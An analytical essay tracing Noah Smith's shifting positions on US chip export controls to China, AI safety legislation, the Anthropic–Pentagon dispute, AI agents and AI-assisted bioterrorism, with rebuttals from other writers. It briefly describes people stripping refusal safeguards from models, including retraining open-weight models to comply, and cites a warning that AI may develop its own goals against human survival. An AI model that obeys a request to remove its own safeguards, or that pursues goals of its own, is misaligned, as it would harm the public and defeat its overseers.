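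A year earlier, Smith had called limits on chip sales useless and said he would have sold China every chip. He had also told Cognitive Revolution that the AI he had in mind was the computer vision inside a drone, "a very different kind of AI" from language models, which he said might at best give soldiers slightly better controls. By January 2026 he counted language models as part of the deterrent. He opened the new post with a long quotation from his December 2024 warning about Trump and did not mention the view he had held in between.

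There is good evidence that Chinese AI companies are short of chips. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their earlier daily level, and that DeepSeek's service often slows down or fails. These are signs of trouble serving customers, but the best Chinese models still trail American ones by only months, even though the institute estimates that America has at least 21 times as much new compute. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation may partly explain why the gap is so small.

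The military part of the argument is weaker still. Smith admitted that it is "not clear how LLMs will be used for military applications", and suggested that they might coordinate drone swarms or carry out large-scale hacking. An advantage this unclear might make Chinese planners cautious, but they could also decide that it doesn't matter.

Labenz objected that China loses less by attacking Taiwan if it can't buy the chips made there. That objection is stronger now that Smith wants to withhold them. In his January post, Smith offered no replacement for the incentive not to attack that he was giving up. Beijing has since weakened that incentive itself by turning down the H200, so how much China would lose doesn't depend only on American policy.

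People who believe superintelligence is near have a stronger reason to protect a lead of a few months. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, calling the H200 decision "nuts". Sullivan and Tal Feldman had written that the choice depends largely on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off. If it levels off, keeping customers around the world may be worth more than a short lead. Smith's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, which makes it easier to accept but also limits how much he can claim for it.

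### Huang against Patel

In April 2026 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, debated the sales with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel argued for withholding chips, though Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that he was playing devil's advocate. Patel cited Mythos, an Anthropic model reported to be unusually good at hacking, and argued that if such models are weapons, it matters who has them first. This was a more specific military use for an AI lead than Smith had offered in January. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026), Smith called the argument coherent but not "slam-dunk", because it relied on many assumptions.

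Huang answered that China already had enough compute to train such a model. He said that Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount, and that because AI calculations can run in parallel, China could connect four or ten times as many older chips, even 7-nanometre ones.

Smith said he could not judge the engineering, but he doubted on economic grounds that cheap old chips wired together could do the job just as well. If they could, he argued, buyers would have no reason to pay Nvidia's prices, and China would not need Nvidia at all. Yet Nvidia was making up to $120 billion a year in profit, mostly from AI chips. Smith also noted that Huang called Chinese researchers "limited in compute" while praising their clever algorithms.

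This is a good reply to the claim that old chips are just as good, but it doesn't show that China needs new ones. Customers will pay extra for a chip that saves electricity, space and engineers' time, even if a larger number of older chips could eventually do the same work. Smith allowed for this when he wrote that Nvidia's chips must be "cheaper and/or faster". Some of those savings are also worth less in China, which generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The Institute for Progress calculated that a Chinese lab could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50% more money, and it expected Beijing to help pay.

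A shortage of the older chips could turn the extra cost into a barrier. The approach requires ten times as many chips, and SMIC can't produce them on that scale without better machines. This is a better answer to Huang than pointing to Nvidia's profits. Smith made the connection when he wrote that the success of the equipment controls was the only reason anyone was still debating chip sales.

### Smuggled and rented chips

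In June 2026 Brookings wrote that the United States was out of China's AI chip market. DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, and Huawei was working on stacking chip layers to get more performance without EUV machines. Brookings considered the reported evasion of the controls too small to show that China still relied heavily on American chips.

Later evidence makes that hard to believe. In *No Red Flags*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At the server power ratings the Institute for Progress uses, that is about 800,000 of Nvidia's top B300 chips or 1.2 million H200s, ignoring the power used for cooling. Even if they arrived over several years, that is a lot compared with the 2 million a year that China might have bought legally.

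Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country of manufacture, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. This proves that servers reach China indirectly, but ordinary servers can legally take the same route. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could explain. They put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, though Amodei had expected smugglers to struggle to hide $10 billion.

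Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. A new US rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips to China, according to BIS (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already providing that much have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

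Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, The Information reported in *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If it loses all overseas compute, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With a year between releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That would be a serious delay, but Moonshot would still be releasing models.

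The evidence about chips inside China is more disputed. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3, and that Huang disagreed. In November Bloomberg published details of a contract to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in China. Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if the documents are genuine, 32 servers with the usual eight chips each would hold only 256.

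The smuggling and renting support Smith's belief that Chinese developers badly want Nvidia's chips, whatever Beijing says about the H200, and partly support his January 2025 claim that a sales ban would not stop China from getting them. Restricting rentals may make the ban work better, but it would also leave China with less to lose if a war stopped production in Taiwan, because the chips Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Indonesia come from the same Taiwanese factories.

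### Smith becomes less worried about China

In *Why I'm becoming a China bear* (7 November 2026), Smith lowered his estimate of Chinese power. He explained that he had always wanted export controls and alliances because he expected China to succeed. He still thought China might become the most powerful single country, but he now doubted that it could dominate the world as the United States once had. He continued to support export controls, friend-shoring and alliances, but with less "desperate urgency", and said they had come to feel "like an insurance policy".

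AI was his biggest reason. He argued that China had organised itself around a kind of production that AI was about to make obsolete, and that it did not adapt well when everything changed. He also thought that Xi's growing paranoia was turning the country inward and that the drive to dominate manufacturing was reaching its limits. China was spending about 4% of GDP a year on manufacturing subsidies. Smith had once relied on the UN projection that China would have 45% of world manufacturing by 2030, but he now preferred estimates of 35 or 36%.

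The lower figure of 36% weakens Smith's earlier case, because American technology would have to make up for a smaller gap in output. But it doesn't overturn that case, because 36% is still enormous, as Smith said, and he allowed that mastery of manufacturing might decide a long war.

His claim about AI is harder to assess, because American controls are one reason Chinese companies have less AI to adapt to. Brookings describes a Chinese government that cares less about having the best model than about getting adequate ones into factories and laboratories quickly. It adds that China has plentiful electricity and that, by some estimates, its models cost a sixth as much to use as American ones. If this approach works, China could adapt to AI faster than Smith expects, even while its models remain months behind American ones.

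## AI safety rules and state control of AI, 2025 to 2026

### The case against "go slow" laws

DeepSeek's success also convinced Smith that American AI safety laws would never work. In his January 2025 post about the company, he singled out two attempts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies building advanced models to test them for safety and report the results to the government. A California bill, SB 1047, would have made companies liable if their models caused a major disaster. By then Trump had cancelled the order and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed the bill. Smith thought reviving them would be a mistake.

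Smith reasoned that testing and liability rules slow companies down by taking up money and time. Washington can impose them only on American companies, and he thought China was unlikely to copy them. Chinese companies would then take the lead, and the Communist Party would decide what happened to the technology.

A year earlier, in 2024, Smith had praised Biden's order for its light touch and written that laws like SB 1047 would probably not slow innovation much. He worried instead that companies would make safety promises no one could check, because nobody knows what a model can do before training it. DeepSeek then showed that China was closer behind than most Americans had thought, which makes any delay more serious. But that doesn't affect how long a delay would be, and Smith didn't explain why he now expected a longer one.

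He still supported some safety measures. He suggested that the government pay for research into alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and for monitoring of how well aligned the systems are. Both would cost the companies little. But a public monitor needs access to models before their release, and a company could refuse unless the law required it to give access.

### How much would safety rules cost?

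In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated how much safety laws would slow American AI development. The laws he examined, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already ran similar tests, had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do its own testing, which would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training its next big model if that training cost at least $25 billion.

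People at AI labs told Alexander that the true figure, including staff and delays, was more like 1%. He thought the next demands, for outside audits and technology that reports where chips are, might add another 1%. By his figures, the United States had ten times China's compute, and making each training run 2% more expensive would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

The laws in this calculation are milder than the ones Smith attacked. Alexander's costs exclude liability, which Smith expected to slow companies more than reporting would. A company afraid of being sued over a catastrophe might hold back a model even if the tests were cheap. Compute may also be the wrong measure. Alexander thought a tenfold advantage in compute was worth one to two years, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. If the American lead is four months, a rule that delayed every model by one month would use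 up a quarter of it. The loss would be smaller if companies could work on the next model while regulators examined the last one.

Alexander also argued that safety rules might help America stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. He accused some opponents of safety laws of worrying about a 1% cost while supporting chip sales that would shrink the American lead far more. That criticism applied to Smith in January 2025, when he opposed safety laws but not chip sales, but no longer applied once he opposed the H200 sales.

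### China's own rules

China was already regulating AI when Smith wrote that it was unlikely to copy American safety laws. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes China's rules for AI services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. Five months before DeepSeek released R1, Sheehan (2024) found in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that safety in the American sense had also moved up Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained tied to geopolitical competition.

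An industry ministry official said in August 2026 that China had written almost 200 important AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), but the number doesn't show how strict they are. On 3 November, a state planning agency official promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China still had no national AI law at that point, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted.

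An American slowdown would not necessarily lead China to slow down. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up.

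The strongest evidence of a change came on 16 November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) by jacquesthibs. Smith was therefore wrong if he meant that China would leave AI unregulated, but his argument depends only on China keeping up its pace, which it has done so far.

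### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In spring 2026 Smith complained that the United States barely regulated AI. His complaint was prompted by a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had worked together since the Biden years. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions, switched to OpenAI and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". If the government enforced that label strictly, it could stop companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google from doing business with Anthropic.

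Smith wrote *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* about a week after the break. Talks had resumed, and he expected the two sides to settle, but they went to court. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

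### The state's monopoly on force

Smith sided with the government on the underlying question, although he calls Amodei a friend and dislikes how the Trump administration behaved. He argued that every state needs a monopoly on the use of force, because a state that a private army can defeat cannot make laws or protect anyone. Americans may own guns, but they may not own a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear bomb. Amodei and many others in the industry expect AI to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons. If they are right, Smith argued, a company that insists on full control of its AI is asking for the right to own a private nuclear arsenal.

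He took much of this from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson objected that nobody had elected Amodei, whereas the Pentagon answers to an elected president. He also thought no government, elected or not, would tolerate an independent power able to rival its army. Smith went further, arguing that the head of a company that alone controlled superintelligence would be "the Emperor of Earth", and that if several companies had it, their leaders would be warlords.

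Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had defended Anthropic on different grounds. He agreed that a private company probably shouldn't use a contract to set military policy, but said the Pentagon should then have cancelled the contract and explained why. Instead, it chose a penalty that Ball said was reserved for companies under the control of foreign adversaries, such as Huawei. He thought every investor would now hear a threat: "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". If the government can do that whenever it invokes national security, he argued, private property no longer means much.

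Smith replied that the dispute was about force rather than law or property. That doesn't answer Ball, whose remedy would have left the government in full control of its army. A company doesn't acquire an army by refusing to sell something to the military. It becomes a rival to the state only if its AI is powerful enough, and Thompson himself wrote that current models obviously aren't. Smith's argument explains why a government might one day have to take control of a company like Anthropic, but it does much less to justify punishing the company in 2026.

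He also told AI companies that they could either submit to the state or try to overthrow it, and that "there is simply no third option". But submitting to the state can mean obeying laws that Congress passes and courts enforce, or doing whatever the Pentagon asks, and Ball was objecting to the latter. A law on who may own and use the most powerful AI would preserve the state's monopoly on force while protecting companies from arbitrary punishment.

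### Agents in everyone's hands

Smith also claims in the post that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, will soon be more dangerous than any gun, and that companies have released them to the public with almost no oversight. This claim doesn't depend on AI ever rivalling an army.

He had only recently come to this view. In 2023 he had argued that language models couldn't destroy humanity because they could only talk. In early 2026, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he admitted that he had failed to foresee models that write and run software with little human help. Such an agent might carry out a task for a criminal instead of just explaining how to do it, as a chatbot could.

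The obvious objection to treating agents as weapons is that cars can also kill crowds, yet governments let the public drive because the economy depends on it. Smith accepts that agents could bring similar benefits. The example supports his case more than he argued, because governments supervise this wide access to a dangerous machine by licensing drivers, registering vehicles and requiring insurance.

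Smith complained that agents came with "no licensing requirements, monitoring, or centralized control", but he didn't say which of these he wanted or how they would work. He suspected that governments had done nothing because nobody had yet used an agent for a terrible attack, much as few people had thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001.

### Engineered disease

Smith most fears a biological attack. In *Here's how we're all going to die* (28 August 2026), he imagined an angry teenager using AI to obtain engineered viruses. He estimated, "off the top of my head", that AI-enabled bioterrorism had about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation and a 30% chance of causing world-changing destruction. He doubted that vaccines would arrive in time even if AI designed them within hours, because distributing the Covid vaccines took months.

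On 4 December, in *AI biosecurity* (2026), Smith and Ramez Naam discussed what to do about the threat of biological weapons. AI can help with defence by designing vaccines and treatments, improving early warning of outbreaks and finding ways to sterilise indoor air. Smith supports this but thinks it can't be enough, because nobody can patch a human body the way a programmer patches software. He therefore also wants to stop people from creating the weapons.

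Some biologists think Smith is exaggerating. Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer, points out that Smith has not. Wilke argues that physics and biology make it unlikely that a designed virus would be both very deadly and very contagious (Belshaw 2026, *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*). Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom Smith quotes, replies to such doubts that failing to see a way to make such a virus doesn't prove that nobody could find one. He says most designs would fail, but someone with many designs might need only one to work.

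The best experimental evidence is reassuring about older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Yet OpenAI's o3, a model of about the same age, scored 43.8% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work that Smith cites, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model's high score on such a test evidently doesn't mean it can make a beginner competent in the laboratory, and Smith relies on these scores more than the trial justifies.

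But the trial is a weak guide to the models of December 2026. In November OpenAI reported laboratory tests of new proteins that its GPT-6 models had designed without specialised biology software. AI has also advanced faster than experts forecast in other fields. In October the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it did so within weeks. Smith concedes that biology differs from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without an experiment. The trial also tested people doing the work themselves, whereas in Smith's story the AI finds a laboratory to do it for the teenager.

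Alexander expects a warning before anything so large. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written in mid-2026, he noted that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents is zero. He argued that AI should make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and he thinks governments would panic and impose strict rules after the first small one. But he acknowledged that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack first, which is what Smith fears.

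### The problem of Chinese open-weight models

In the spring post, Smith's teenager removed the safeguards from Claude, an American product that an American law could cover. By August he was using a Chinese model with its safeguards already removed. An American licensing law would do nothing about that model, an objection Smith had raised against safety laws in January 2025. Alexander explains that even if a developer trains an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone can retrain it to comply. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, likewise sees the popularity of Chinese open models as exposing the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

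The spring post doesn't mention open-weight models. Smith came closer to an answer in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), published on 14 September after Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Its subtitle includes the line "we need to make CHINA properly scared". If that worked, it would meet his old objection, which assumed that China would not follow American rules. A Chinese government that feared the same disaster would have its own reasons to restrict dangerous models.

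Webster writes that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing their models but has so far chosen not to. In July Xi called for encouraging open source and for better protection against losing control of AI, and Webster concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two. In a sign of growing concern, China's minister of state security called in September for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but the Chinese account of the meeting gives little detail.

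Smith wants to convince Beijing that advanced AI is too dangerous to spread freely, but he also supports export controls that deny China the chips to build it. The controls make Beijing harder to persuade, because Chinese officials who already suspect that safety warnings are a way to hold China back will have little reason to change their minds. And if Xu is right that the dangers become visible only at the frontier, slowing China down also means its own developers will see them later.

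Some American rules could still help without China's cooperation. Running the most capable open-weight models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so most people who want to use one have to rent computing power. The US government could require American data centres to watch for dangerous uses. It could also regulate the laboratories that make biological material to order, regardless of which AI model the customer used. Neither rule would apply to foreign suppliers, and in Smith's August story the viruses come from an unlicensed laboratory in eastern Europe.
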